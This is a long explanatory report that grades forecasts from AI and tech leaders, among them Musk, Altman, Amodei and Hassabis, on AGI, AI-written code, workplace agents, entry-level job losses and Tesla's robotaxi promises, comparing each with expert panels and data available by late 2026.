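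**Musk.** His 2024 forecast is the only one in the table whose date has passed, and it failed. The full wording begins with "My guess is", according to *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (Marcus, 2026), a post by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry. *Smarter Than Elon* (Tangermann) reports that in the same month as that forecast, Musk defined AGI as "smarter than the smartest human" and allowed up to two years for it. That limit ran out in April 2026.

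Musk's own later statements are good evidence that the forecast failed. Gizmodo (2025) reported a few weeks before the end of 2025 that he expected AGI within a couple of years, perhaps in 2026. In April 2024 he had said that AI would probably exceed all humans combined in five years. In July 2026 he told The Economist that this would take another five years (Advanced Television, *Musk*, 2026), so the date had slipped from 2029 to 2031.

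Musk's August 2026 forecast moves his old one from 2025 to 2027, but it also leaves out physical work, so Marcus is not quite right to describe it as only a change of date. The new forecast requires superhuman results at everything people do on a computer, so it would be wrong if people still did even one ordinary computer task better. *Elon Musk Says AI Could Master Every Field By 2028* (Mehta, 2026) reports that in September Musk allowed more time, saying that AI could outperform people in all fields by the end of 2027 or 2028.

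Musk has made fewer forecasts about AGI than his reputation suggests. Of his six entries in Keenable's list, four concern self-driving cars and two concern machine intelligence, both due in 2025. In 2022 he said that AGI would most likely arrive by 2029, a forecast that is still open. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) offered him the bet described in their title, *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*.

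In *The Intelligence Age* (2024), Altman wrote that superintelligence might arrive in a few thousand days but could take longer. Three thousand days from the essay's publication is late 2032. In February 2025 he wrote that systems that "start to point to AGI" were "coming into view", but gave no date and no way to test this. Marcus reports that in September 2026 Altman said he had not expected a year earlier to be on a short path to superintelligence, and now thought it "may happen". Musk's dates have mostly moved later since 2024, while Altman's seem to be getting closer. One of Altman's forecasts has come true. He wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) that 2026 would likely bring systems that could work out new insights, and AI has since solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve.

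Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gives the most detailed definition. *The Adolescence of Technology*, his January 2026 essay (Fortune, 2026), describes "powerful AI" as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. Such AI can use a computer as a remote worker does, work alone for hours, days or weeks, and run as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei allows that powerful AI could be "considerably further out" than one to two years.

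Amodei's earlier essay, *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), has a similar hedge. As quoted by AI for Less Suffering, he thought powerful AI "could come as early as 2026" but could also "take much longer". Barfield's March 2025 article quoted only the first half. Anthropic also dropped the hedge that month, when it cited the essay and told the White House science office that it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027. If 2026 ended without powerful AI, the essay would not be wrong, but the company's forecast would have only a few months left.

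Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told reporters in March 2025 that AGI was five to ten years away. AI Forecast Ledger lists that forecast as pending. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, he stood by his estimate of a 50% chance of AGI by the end of the decade. His forecast is the only one in the table with a date, a definition and a probability, but a single outcome can't show whether 50% was right.

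### How close is AI in December 2026?

AI has met some of the conditions in these forecasts. Amodei's definition includes the ability to prove unsolved theorems, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis clearly meets that condition. Agents also often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

Other results fall well short of "anything digital". OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) reports that in October its agents completed, without help, about 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. The five best answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right on repeated tries and on close variants of each question. Most errors involved visual perception.

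Given a doubling in seven months, it would be a mistake to rule out Musk's 2027 date. But his forecast requires AI to beat people at every digital task, including those where it improves slowest, and the average rate of improvement is weak evidence about those tasks.

### What outside panels expect

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, an American research group, asked a panel of experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments) when AGI would exist. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

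The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming they would, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance of 2039 or earlier and a 75% chance of 2065 or earlier, and the superforecasters' median date was 2047. Including the 20% chance that the panel wouldn't agree by 2100 moves the experts' median date to the late 2050s.

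The panel's caution is no proof that the executives are wrong, because such panels have also erred, usually by expecting progress to be too slow:

- In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance to AI reaching gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6%, according to Forecasting Research Institute (2025). AI did it in July 2025.
- Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are seven famous mathematical problems, each with a $1 million prize. The Riemann hypothesis is one of them, and AI proved it about a year after the paper appeared.
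- In spring 2026, the median expert expected that by the end of the year the best AI would complete software tasks of 3.4 hours with 80% success. The evaluator METR measured 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey had even closed.

The second forecast was not wrong, since 60% by 2040 allows for an early success. But spread evenly over 15 years, that chance would be only about 4% for the first year. The panel also gave its AGI dates before the mathematical results of autumn 2026, which might have changed some members' minds.

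A panel that underestimated how soon AI would reach certain benchmarks can still be right about the broad milestone. An olympiad is one well-defined task with a clear score, while the panel's test covers every mainly non-physical occupation, and AI fails it by lagging in just one.

### Late, wrong or redefined

The pioneers were right about the direction of progress. Computers now play chess better than any person, and they prove important theorems. The journalist Dylan Matthews concedes something similar about more recent believers in *The AI people have been right a lot*. He recalls thinking that people who built careers on AI's importance were making a poor bet, which then succeeded beyond anything he had imagined. But Simon's date of 1967 and Musk's of 2025 were wrong, and anyone who planned around them planned badly.

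Muehlhauser recounts that some early researchers thought a machine that played great chess would have reached the core of human thought. The forecast of such a machine came true with Deep Blue, but Deep Blue could only play chess, so those researchers were wrong about why the achievement would matter.

A speaker can also claim success by choosing an easier test. Jensen Huang told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI had already arrived, according to R&D World. His test was whether an AI agent could build a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He put the chance of 100,000 such agents building a company like Nvidia at zero. AI has not met the Forecasting Research Institute's test for AGI.

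Sandkühler and colleagues show that similar questions can produce very different forecasts. The researchers who gave 2047 for machines outperforming people at every task gave 2116 for the full automation of every occupation. Some of the gap between executives and panels may therefore come from different ideas of human-level AI. Those differences can't explain Musk's August 2026 forecast, because his date is 20 years earlier than the panel's even though, for work done on a computer, his test is at least as hard apart from the panel's limit on cost.

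## How have forecasts about AI writing code and replacing workers turned out?

Forecasts of human-level AI rarely include a number that anyone can check, but Dario Amodei gave one for programming in a talk at the Council on Foreign Relations on 10 March 2025. He said the industry was not far from AI writing "90 percent of the code", and added, "I think we'll be there in three to six months". He also said that "in twelve months, we may be in a world" where AI writes "essentially all of the code". The six-month deadline passed on 10 September 2025 and the twelve-month deadline on 10 March 2026.

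In the transcript of the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), Amodei said programmers would still decide what an application was for, design it and judge whether it was secure. He expected AI to make them more productive at first and eventually to take over those tasks too. He gave no probability for his forecasts about code, using "I think" for the forecast that AI would write 90% of it and "may" for the forecast that AI would write the rest. He said he was 70% or 80% confident of a different claim, that AI would match Nobel Prize winners in many fields within two to four years.

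### Whose code, and which lines?

Amodei did not say whose code he meant, but if he meant all the world's code, the forecast failed. ITPro's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction about AI in software development* reached that verdict six months after the forecast. It cited Google, where AI wrote over a quarter of new code in late 2024, and Microsoft, whose head put the share at 20% to 30% in April 2025. Both figures were already old by then. Nolan (2026), in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%*, cites a broader study from the journal Science, which estimated that AI wrote about 29% of the Python functions (small units of a program) from the United States on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The share was lower in other countries. The study came out in January 2026, so its data are somewhat older, but AI's share of the world's code would have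 had to triple to reach 90%.

In October 2025, Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on AI safety, tested the forecast on more favourable terms by counting only the code at Anthropic. The result still depends on which lines are counted. Engineers merge some code into the shared programs that colleagues and customers use. They also write scripts that they run once and throw away, and AI writes a larger share of those. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* estimated both shares from public remarks and private conversations with employees.

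Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, wrote in January 2026 that AI had produced all of his code for more than two months. An OpenAI researcher who posts under the name roon said the same of his. Anthropic then published a measured figure in *When AI builds itself*, where a footnote explains why its leaders quote a higher one.

| Date | Who gave the figure | What it covers | AI's share |
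|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Amodei | Code written at Anthropic | "70, 80, 90%" |
| October 2025 | Redwood Research | Merged code | About 50% |
| October 2025 | Redwood Research | All useful code, including one-off scripts | Probably closer to 90% than 50% |
| January 2026 | Cherny | Code across the company | "Pretty much 100%" |
| January 2026 | An Anthropic spokesperson | Code across the company | 70% to 90% |
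| May 2026 | Anthropic | Merged code | More than 80% |
| Mid-2026 | Anthropic's leaders | All code, including scripts and experiments | 90% or more |

Two news sites highlighted different figures from the same Anthropic report. The Decoder put "over 90%" in its headline, while The Next Web titled its article *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

If only merged code counts, which is what people usually mean by the code an engineer has written, Amodei's forecast was wrong in September 2025 and nearly right by May 2026. Anthropic thinks its 80% figure understates Claude's share, because its tools fail to credit Claude with some lines and the remainder includes code that other software generated automatically. Redwood Research's guess that reaching 90% would take nine to 15 months, instead of three to six, looks about right. If scripts also count, the forecast may have come true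 on time, but nobody has published a count.

An error of about half a year is small compared with Herbert Simon's 30-year error on chess, but it is as long as the forecast's whole horizon. In 2026 Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the technology had advanced about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two", and that he might not have predicted the specific direction of code. With a margin of error that wide, he had little basis for a forecast of three to six months.

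The missed forecast doesn't prove overconfidence either. Redwood Research suggests reading "three to six months" as a 50% chance within about four and a half months, which implies roughly a 65% chance within six. A well-calibrated forecaster would get about a third of such forecasts wrong.

Amodei's later comments are harder to defend. In October 2025 he told Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, that some people thought the prediction was wrong, but that within Anthropic and several companies it worked with "that is absolutely true". When Benioff asked whether he meant all the code at Anthropic, Amodei said it was true on many teams, but not uniformly. Redwood Research believed that only a minority of teams had reached 90%. Journalists reported his first statement, and Redwood Research blames Amodei more than the journalists, because he never clearly corrected it and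 had an incentive to let people think he had been right. It also praised him for making a forecast that people could check, and worried that its criticism would discourage others from doing so.

Amodei's twelve-month forecast can't be strictly false, because he said only that the outcome "may" happen. But two months after the twelve months ended, AI's share of the code merged at Anthropic was still short of "essentially all", and Anthropic was an unusually heavy user of AI.

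### What a share of lines measures

John Gruber, who writes the technology blog Daring Fireball, had saved the forecast so that he could laugh at it a year later. But in *Claim Chowder* (2026), he wrote that AI may well have been generating 90% of the world's new lines of code, and probably more. He had no measurement, and given the 29% in the Science study, his estimate may have been too high. He objected that the forecast sounded as if AI would write the lines that programmers used to write, when much of AI's code was for services and apps that nobody would otherwise have built.

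AI could write 90% of a company's code without taking over any of its programmers' work. This would happen if the programmers kept writing 1,000 lines a week and AI added 9,000 lines of small tools that the company would never have paid anyone to make. Something like this seems to be happening on a large scale. Anthropic reports that programmers made about one billion commits (saved batches of changes) on GitHub in 2025, and that by mid-2026 they and their AI systems were making 275 million a week, about 14 times the 2025 rate.

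A typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If Claude wrote 80% of them, the other 20% would still be 1.6 times the engineer's entire daily output in 2024. Some of those lines are automatically generated, so engineers aren't necessarily typing more than before, but the percentage of code written by AI is a poor measure of how much human work it has replaced.

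Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. When it polled 130 research staff in March 2026, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much as they would without AI, and the company expects the true figure was lower. Code review has become a bottleneck because people can't read code as fast as Claude writes it. Amodei said people thought his forecast had failed because Anthropic had not fired 90% of its engineers, but that he had never predicted it would.

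### Did agents join the workforce in 2025?

Sam Altman's forecast went beyond programming. In January 2025 he wrote that "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" that year and "materially change the output of companies". An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks with many steps by itself. Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's product chief, gave filling in paperwork and booking hotel rooms as examples of such tasks.

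A year later, the computer scientist and writer Cal Newport described in *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?* how ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI released for such errands, spent 14 minutes failing to choose an item from a drop-down menu on a property website. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in 2025 that the industry had been overpredicting and that "the Decade of the Agent" would be a more accurate name than the year of the agent.

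Newport's conclusion that nothing Altman and Weil forecast happened is too sweeping, even though he mentions the success of programming agents. When Anthropic released an early version of Claude Code in February 2025, Claude was writing a low single-digit percentage of the company's merged code. By October, if Redwood Research's estimate is right, it was writing half. So agents did change the output of at least one company in 2025, although Anthropic makes the agents and had a strong reason to use them early.

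Even OpenAI's median researcher made only modest use of coding agents at the start of 2026, according to the company's *Research acceleration* (September 2026). By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices customers pay, and since around June agents had been running for more total hours than people worked. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) says that agents took off in programming in 2026 for pretty much everyone, OpenAI included. Altman's forecast came true on a narrow reading, since he wrote only of the "first" agents, but it was about a year early for most programmers. Agents for booking hotels and doing paperwork took longer still.

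In March 2026, months after the year in Altman's forecast had ended, OpenAI's agents finished only 23% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. By October that rate had doubled, and the rate for four-to-eight-hour tasks had risen from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). In October, agents succeeded at 79% of jobs that involved watching over a training run (the long computation that produces a model), but at only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

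An agent that finishes under a quarter of half-day assignments alone can still be worth using, because it is cheap and quick, and a researcher can start several at once. But no manager would keep an employee with that record, and the agent is more like a tool than a colleague. This was the situation in March 2026 at one of the companies best placed to use agents.

These rates depend on what researchers choose to delegate. They understate progress if researchers hand over harder jobs as agents improve, and overstate it if researchers learn which jobs suit agents. The task lengths are also estimates. For the September report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether each task had succeeded and dropped tasks with unclear outcomes.

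Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, made a bolder forecast in the same month as Altman. He told the podcaster Joe Rogan that "probably in 2025" Meta and its rivals would have an AI that could work as "a sort of mid-level engineer". He was early, though by how much depends on how loosely "sort of" is read. Mid-level engineers carry out assignments that last days or weeks. By March 2026 Anthropic's best model could complete software tasks of about 12 hours half the time, on a benchmark with clear instructions and automatic checks. On the messier work of OpenAI's researchers, agents completed 13% of four-to-eight-hour tasks on their own that month.

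Nolan reports that Amodei made a more ambitious forecast at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, saying the industry might be six to twelve months from AI doing most or all of a software engineer's work from start to finish. That period ends in January 2027. OpenAI's October figures cover research staff rather than the whole industry, but a 25% success rate on serving code makes it unlikely that the forecast will come true by then.

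### The automated research intern

In October 2025 Altman announced that OpenAI would have an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026 and a full automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. On 6 September 2026 OpenAI said it had met the first target, "according to our measurements".

OpenAI defines a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) points out that no outsider helped choose the target, define it or judge whether OpenAI had reached it. The definition also includes no success rate, so a system that completed a three-day task only once in ten attempts could be said to meet it.

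Much of OpenAI's evidence concerns how heavily researchers use agents. The most quoted figure is that by mid-August the research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. This counts the hours agents spend running, whether or not they achieve anything, so it doesn't mean agents did three times as much research as people. Researchers also ran more experiments than ever, but OpenAI notes that they had far more computing power too.

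More direct evidence is that, over the previous six months, agents had needed at least one human intervention in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed successfully. That is compatible with a definition that allows human direction, and real interns need help too. But the figure doesn't cover tasks of a few days, which are several times longer. Attendance at office hours at OpenAI may be more persuasive evidence than the statistics. Some teams used to hold these sessions to help researchers with their experiments, but attendance fell so much in 2026 that one team stopped holding them. Researchers had apparently found that agents could answer their questions.

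The claim is plausible but more modest than the word "intern" suggests. High-level planning made up very little of what the agents wrote, and OpenAI says people still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue. An outside evaluator could settle the matter by giving the system a fixed set of tasks lasting several days and publishing how many it finished. The 2028 target will need such a test even more, because an "automated AI researcher" has no natural measure of success.

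### Half of entry-level office jobs

On 28 May 2025, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reported Amodei's most alarming forecast, that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise American unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years, meaning between May 2026 and May 2030. The figures come from Axios's paraphrase, which uses the word "could" and gives no probability. Amodei said he was speaking out so that governments and other AI companies would prepare.

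Dario Amodei repeated his warning about white-collar job losses in an essay in January 2026. *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that by May he was changing what he said about office jobs. In July, Peter McCrory, head of economics at Amodei's company, Anthropic, argued that AI had caused no material rise in American unemployment (Fortune, 2026). They could both be right, since Amodei's deadline is still more than three years away, but the early end of his range has passed without anything like the effect he described.

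The best evidence for his warning comes from hiring. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) summarises a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by a former commerce secretary. The United States had about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if the growth of 2005 to 2019 had continued. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers found that the shortfall came from a lack of hiring rather than from layoffs.

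This is what one would expect if AI were taking over routine junior work, because it is easier to leave a vacancy unfilled than to dismiss someone. Consistent with this, the report also found that in industries that use AI widely, the share of job advertisements for entry-level posts was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026, while in the economy as a whole it had hardly changed.

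These numbers are small next to the forecast. If entry-level jobs were falling at a steady rate towards half by May 2030, about 15% of them would have gone by now. White-collar employment as a whole is down by about 2% since April 2023. In an American labour force of around 170 million, 10% unemployment would mean about 17 million people out of work, and many of the 1.5 million people no longer in office jobs presumably found other work. But Amodei did not predict a steady decline, and losses could come late and fast if agents keep improving at the pace shown in OpenAI's figures.

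The cause is also in doubt. The researchers themselves mention higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom. April 2023 came soon after that boom, so some fall was likely without AI. Burning Glass Institute's *Rough time for office workers* (2026) dates the losses in finance, information and business services to late 2022, about when ChatGPT appeared and long before agents could do much office work. AI can hardly explain the early decline, though it may explain more of the later decline. Gad Levanon (2026), the institute's chief economist, adds that the working-age population has stopped growing, so the 2005 to 2019 trend is a doubtful guide to how many jobs to expect now. He also thinks AI is starting to eliminate office jobs, and notes that unemployment is high among young college graduates though not overall.

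Economists could better separate these causes by comparing similar companies that did and did not adopt AI, or similar jobs that AI can and cannot do. The comparison of entry-level advertisements partly does this. But industries that use AI widely, such as software, may also have overhired the most during the pandemic, and companies' explanations of their job cuts are unreliable.

No official statistic counts "entry-level white-collar jobs", so two economists could reach different verdicts on the forecast in 2030 from the same figures. Grading it would require a measure chosen in advance, such as the number of people under 27 in office occupations, and a starting level to compare it with. It would also require rules for how to grade the forecast if new kinds of junior job replace the old ones, or if cheaper work increases demand, as it did for radiologists.

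The warning may also change the outcome. Governments that believe it may create jobs or subsidise training, which would make a useful warning look wrong. Employers may also stop hiring because of it, and that could make a bad forecast seem accurate.

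## How have promises of self-driving cars turned out?

Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla, has been telling customers and investors for more than ten years when its cars will drive themselves. Few other heads of AI companies have been giving dates for long enough to show what happens to someone who keeps missing them. Most of Musk's dates have passed, so one can check how often he was right and whether the misses harmed him.

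"Self-driving" can describe a car that a person must supervise or one that needs no supervision. Tesla sells a program called Full Self-Driving (FSD), which steers, brakes and follows a route while the owner watches the road, ready to take over. Musk has mostly promised driverless cars, which need nobody watching, so a passenger can sleep. Tesla calls this "unsupervised" driving.

### Musk's dates

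| When he spoke | What he promised | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| October 2016 | A Tesla would drive from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 "without the need for a single touch" | Tesla made no such drive |
| April 2019 | "Next year for sure" over a million robotaxis (taxis that drive themselves) would be on the road | Tesla had none in 2020 and started with 10 to 12 cars in June 2025 |
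| July 2025 | Self-driving taxis for "probably half the population of the US" by the end of the year | Tesla served Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area, with an employee in each car |
| April 2026 | Driverless service in "a dozen or so" states by the end of 2026 | Two states, Texas and Florida, by early December |
| April 2026 | Unsupervised driving in customers' own cars, "probably" in the last quarter of 2026 | In October, Tesla moved the date to the second quarter of 2027 |
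| December 2026 | Unsupervised driving will work "everywhere on Earth next year" | Still open |

Musk made the first promise to reporters and the next two to investors. MuskOmeter's *Tracking Elon Musk Predictions*, a satirical website that still gives dates and sources, lists the two from April 2026.

In February 2018 Musk said Tesla could have made the coast-to-coast drive by its deadline, the end of 2017, but only with software written specially for the route. At the end of 2025, eight years after that deadline, a Tesla owner named David Moss reported that Full Self-Driving had taken him from Los Angeles to South Carolina without his intervening. Moss sat at the wheel throughout the trip.

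Musk expected to reach a million robotaxis through a software update that would turn customers' existing cars into taxis. Tesla built its millionth car in March 2020, but the software was not ready. He hedged his 2025 promise more, saying "probably" and making it subject to regulators' approval. He still missed it by a wide margin, because Austin and the Bay Area together hold about 3% of Americans.

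Regulation explains little of this record, although Musk often names regulators as the likely cause of any delay. Texas, where Tesla has its headquarters, has allowed driverless cars since 2017, but Tesla began removing the safety monitors from its Austin taxis only in January 2026. In January 2025, Musk had said the service would start that June with nobody in the cars. It opened on time but with a safety monitor in each car, so driverless service began about seven months late, a much smaller miss than his promise of robotaxis in 2020.

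MuskOmeter lists 94 of Musk's predictions about all his companies and has judged 73 of them. It counts eight as right and on time, 14 as right but late, five as partly right and 46 as failed. The site does not claim to have collected every prediction, and its visitors may be more likely to submit a spectacular failure than a dull success. But even if it had missed 20 predictions that came true on time, fewer than a third of the judged predictions would have done so.

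*Elon Musk Is "99% Confident" Tesla's Unsupervised Self-Driving Will Work Everywhere* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that Musk told shareholders on 3 December 2026 that he was 99% confident driverless cars would work everywhere in 2027. He rarely gives a probability. If the forecast fails, its squared error will be 0.98, compared with 0.25 for a 50% forecast.

Musk's forecast that Teslas will be able to drive themselves worldwide in 2027 may be hard to grade. According to trend's *Tesla sollen laut Musk 2027 weltweit autonom fahren können* (2026), he said he would be shocked if the software did not work all over the world, but that regulators would decide where people could use it. His forecast is therefore about what the software will be able to do, which would be hard to disprove in a country that bans driverless cars. A fair test would be whether a Tesla can take an ordinary owner anywhere with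 nobody supervising it, in places that allow driverless cars.

Tesla's own plans are more modest than that. In October its head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, said unsupervised driving in customers' cars would begin with those that owners add to Tesla's taxi fleet (Lambert 2026, *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones*). The cars would drive themselves only where the taxis already run. Musk told the December meeting that Tesla had to be careful about expanding.

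### What Tesla runs in late 2026

By December 2026, Tesla's taxis were operating in eight cities in Texas and Florida, according to 新浪汽车's *特斯拉股东大会* (2026), a Chinese report on the company's shareholder meeting. Tesla also runs a service in the Bay Area, where every car still has a safety driver. Lambert explains that California requires one because Tesla has not applied for the driverless permits, which would require it to give the state more data.

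Tesla's robotaxi fleet has more than 1,300 vehicles, according to a volunteer tracking site cited in Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*. Some are ordinary Model Ys, and others are Cybercabs, two-seaters with no steering wheel or pedals. Cybercabs carry passengers in Austin and Dallas, and Tesla plans to start using them in Miami on 10 December.

Tesla's Robotaxi service area in Austin grew from about 272 square miles early in the year to 689 in December, according to 凤凰网's *特斯拉Robotaxi车队行驶里程突破1000万英里，奥斯汀服务区扩大56%* (2026), although enthusiasts found they could not order a ride in every part of it. The fleet now drives about 230,000 miles a day, nearly three times as many as six weeks earlier, according to the same report.

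Tesla announced in December that its robotaxis had driven 10 million autonomous miles. Kothari notes that the company did not say whether this included miles with a supervisor aboard. Driverless miles could account for most of the total, since they stood at nearly 2 million at the end of September and the growth in daily mileage since then would add roughly 8 million.

People do some of the driving in Tesla's robotaxis. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla, reviews the crash reports that companies must file with NHTSA, the federal road safety agency. In five of Tesla's reports, an employee was driving the taxi by remote control when it crashed. In four of these, the car had stopped or could not continue by itself. Motorhead found no crash under remote control in more than 2,700 reports from Waymo, owned by Google's parent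 company Alphabet, and Zoox, another robotaxi company.

### Are Tesla's taxis safe?

Tesla's robotaxis had a poor early safety record. CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas* counted 14 crashes between June 2025 and January 2026, two of which caused minor injuries. Fortune (2026) calculated a rate of one crash every 57,000 miles, about four times the rate for human drivers by Tesla's own measure. The cars had safety monitors aboard and presumably would have crashed more often without them. However, the comparison with human drivers is too harsh, because companies have to report minor bumps that a private driver might never mention.

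The newsletter Motorhead counts 24 crashes of Tesla taxis with no monitor aboard through the end of September, nine from May to July and 15 in August and September. It treats the increase as a sign that the taxis are becoming less safe, but mileage grew faster than crashes. In July, Tesla reported 380,000 driverless miles (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*), which implies about one crash every 50,000 miles by the end of that month. Over the next two months, the taxis covered roughly 1.5 million miles, or about 100,000 per crash. The numbers are small, but they suggest improvement.

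Tesla says its driverless service caused no injuries between 22 January and 18 October. Yet the federal reports include a driverless crash from August or September in which someone went to hospital. Both can be true only if Tesla leaves out injuries it blames on others. Tesla's 2 million miles are also too few to show whether its taxis have more or fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers, who have one only once in several million miles.

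### Other companies' early promises

Leaders at other companies shared Musk's optimism. In August 2016, Ford promised a car without a steering wheel for taxi services by 2021, and BMW was aiming to have fully automated cars in production in 2021. John Zimmer, a co-founder of the ride-hailing company Lyft, wrote in 2016 that self-driving cars would provide most of its rides within five years. General Motors told investors in November 2017 that it would launch a robotaxi service in large cities in 2019.

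All four predictions were wrong. Ford's chief executive admitted in 2019 that the industry had overestimated how soon the cars would arrive, and in 2022 Ford wrote off $2.7 billion when Argo AI, the self-driving company it had backed, closed. General Motors' subsidiary Cruise did carry passengers without drivers in San Francisco, but in October 2023 one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path, and California suspended Cruise's permits. General Motors stopped funding robotaxis in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion.

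Waymo began as Google's self-driving project. In 2012, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said ordinary people would be able to try the technology within five years. The public could ride without a driver in the Phoenix suburbs from October 2020, about three years after Brin's deadline. In 2018, Waymo announced that it would buy up to 20,000 electric Jaguars over the next few years, enough for about a million trips a day. Eight years later, it provides over half a million trips a week, about a fourteenth of that rate.

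Waymo is still far ahead of its rivals. Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no one but passengers aboard by the end of June 2026, according to *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026). The forecasting company FutureSearch reports that Waymo's weekly driverless mileage rose from about 3.9 million in the spring to 6 million by 24 November. Tesla's pace in early December comes to about 1.6 million miles a week, a little over a quarter of Waymo's November figure. In mid-October, Tesla's pace was about a seventh of Waymo's spring average.

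Musk declared victory over Waymo in October, when Tesla drove 438,000 driverless miles in Austin in one week and a chart showed Waymo at 406,000. "It was never a real contest," he wrote. Lambert points out that the chart compared Tesla's best week with Waymo's average for April to June, and covered only one city. Musk also predicted that month that Tesla would eventually carry more than half of all passenger miles in any country that lets it operate freely, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克大胆预测：只要不受监管限制，特斯拉终将主导全球客运市场* (2026). He invited people to check the forecast later but gave no date.

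Waymo's safety data are stronger because its cars have driven much further. When it raised $16 billion in February, Waymo (2026) reported that its cars had 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries over 127 million miles than human drivers would have had. In September, Waymo (2026) estimated that its cars had prevented 841 crashes with injuries over 270 million miles. These are the company's own calculations and depend on which human drivers it chose for comparison, but it publishes its data and method so that others can check them.

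Waymo is about to miss a target, though. Tekedra Mawakana, one of its two chief executives, said people should expect a million trips a week by the end of 2026, according to Technology Magazine's *Waymo Targets One Million Weekly Autonomous Trips by 2026*. In December 2025, Waymo's *2025 year in review* (2025) still described the company as on course to reach that number. Waymo reached 500,000 weekly trips in March 2026 and was still saying "over half a million" on 17 November. Even if trips had grown as fast as miles since the spring, it would be providing about 750,000 a week.

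### Have the misses cost Tesla anything?

Anyone who bought Tesla shares on the day Musk made one of his failed promises, and still holds them, has done well. The table adjusts for share splits and uses the price of about $425 on 3 December 2026.

| Promise | Tesla's share price that day | Growth since | Growth of the S&P 500 index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coast-to-coast drive, October 2016 | About $14 | About 31 times | 3.4 times |
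| A million robotaxis, April 2019 | About $18 | About 24 times | 2.5 times |
| Half the US population, July 2025 | About $333 | 1.3 times | 1.1 times |

This doesn't show that investors rewarded the promises, because Tesla's annual car sales also grew, from about 76,000 in 2016 to 1.8 million in 2023. Hardly any other carmaker had thought this possible, and such growth justified a higher share price whatever Tesla's chief executive said about robotaxis. The years since 2023 are better evidence. Tesla's car sales fell in 2024 and again in 2025, yet its shares are about 70% higher than at the end of 2023, so something other than current car sales is supporting the price.

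Analysts mostly agree that investors value Tesla so highly because of self-driving, along with its plans for humanoid robots. Musk said in 2022 that solving self-driving was the difference between Tesla being worth a lot of money and being worth "basically zero". Ehsan puts the company's value at $1.68 trillion, about 196 times the profit that analysts expect for 2027. At 20 times profit, a common price for a mature company, Tesla would be worth about a tenth as much. ARK Invest, a fund manager that owns Tesla shares, attributed nearly 90% of the value it forecast for 2029 to robotaxis. JPMorgan's analyst Ryan Brinkman valued the shares at $150 in late 2025, about a third of their price then.

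The promises have also helped Tesla raise money. About ten days after forecasting a million robotaxis, Tesla began selling shares and bonds that raised more than $2 billion. CNBC reported that Musk told investors on a call about the sale that self-driving would make Tesla a $500 billion company. Tesla passed that value in November 2020, when it had no robotaxis.

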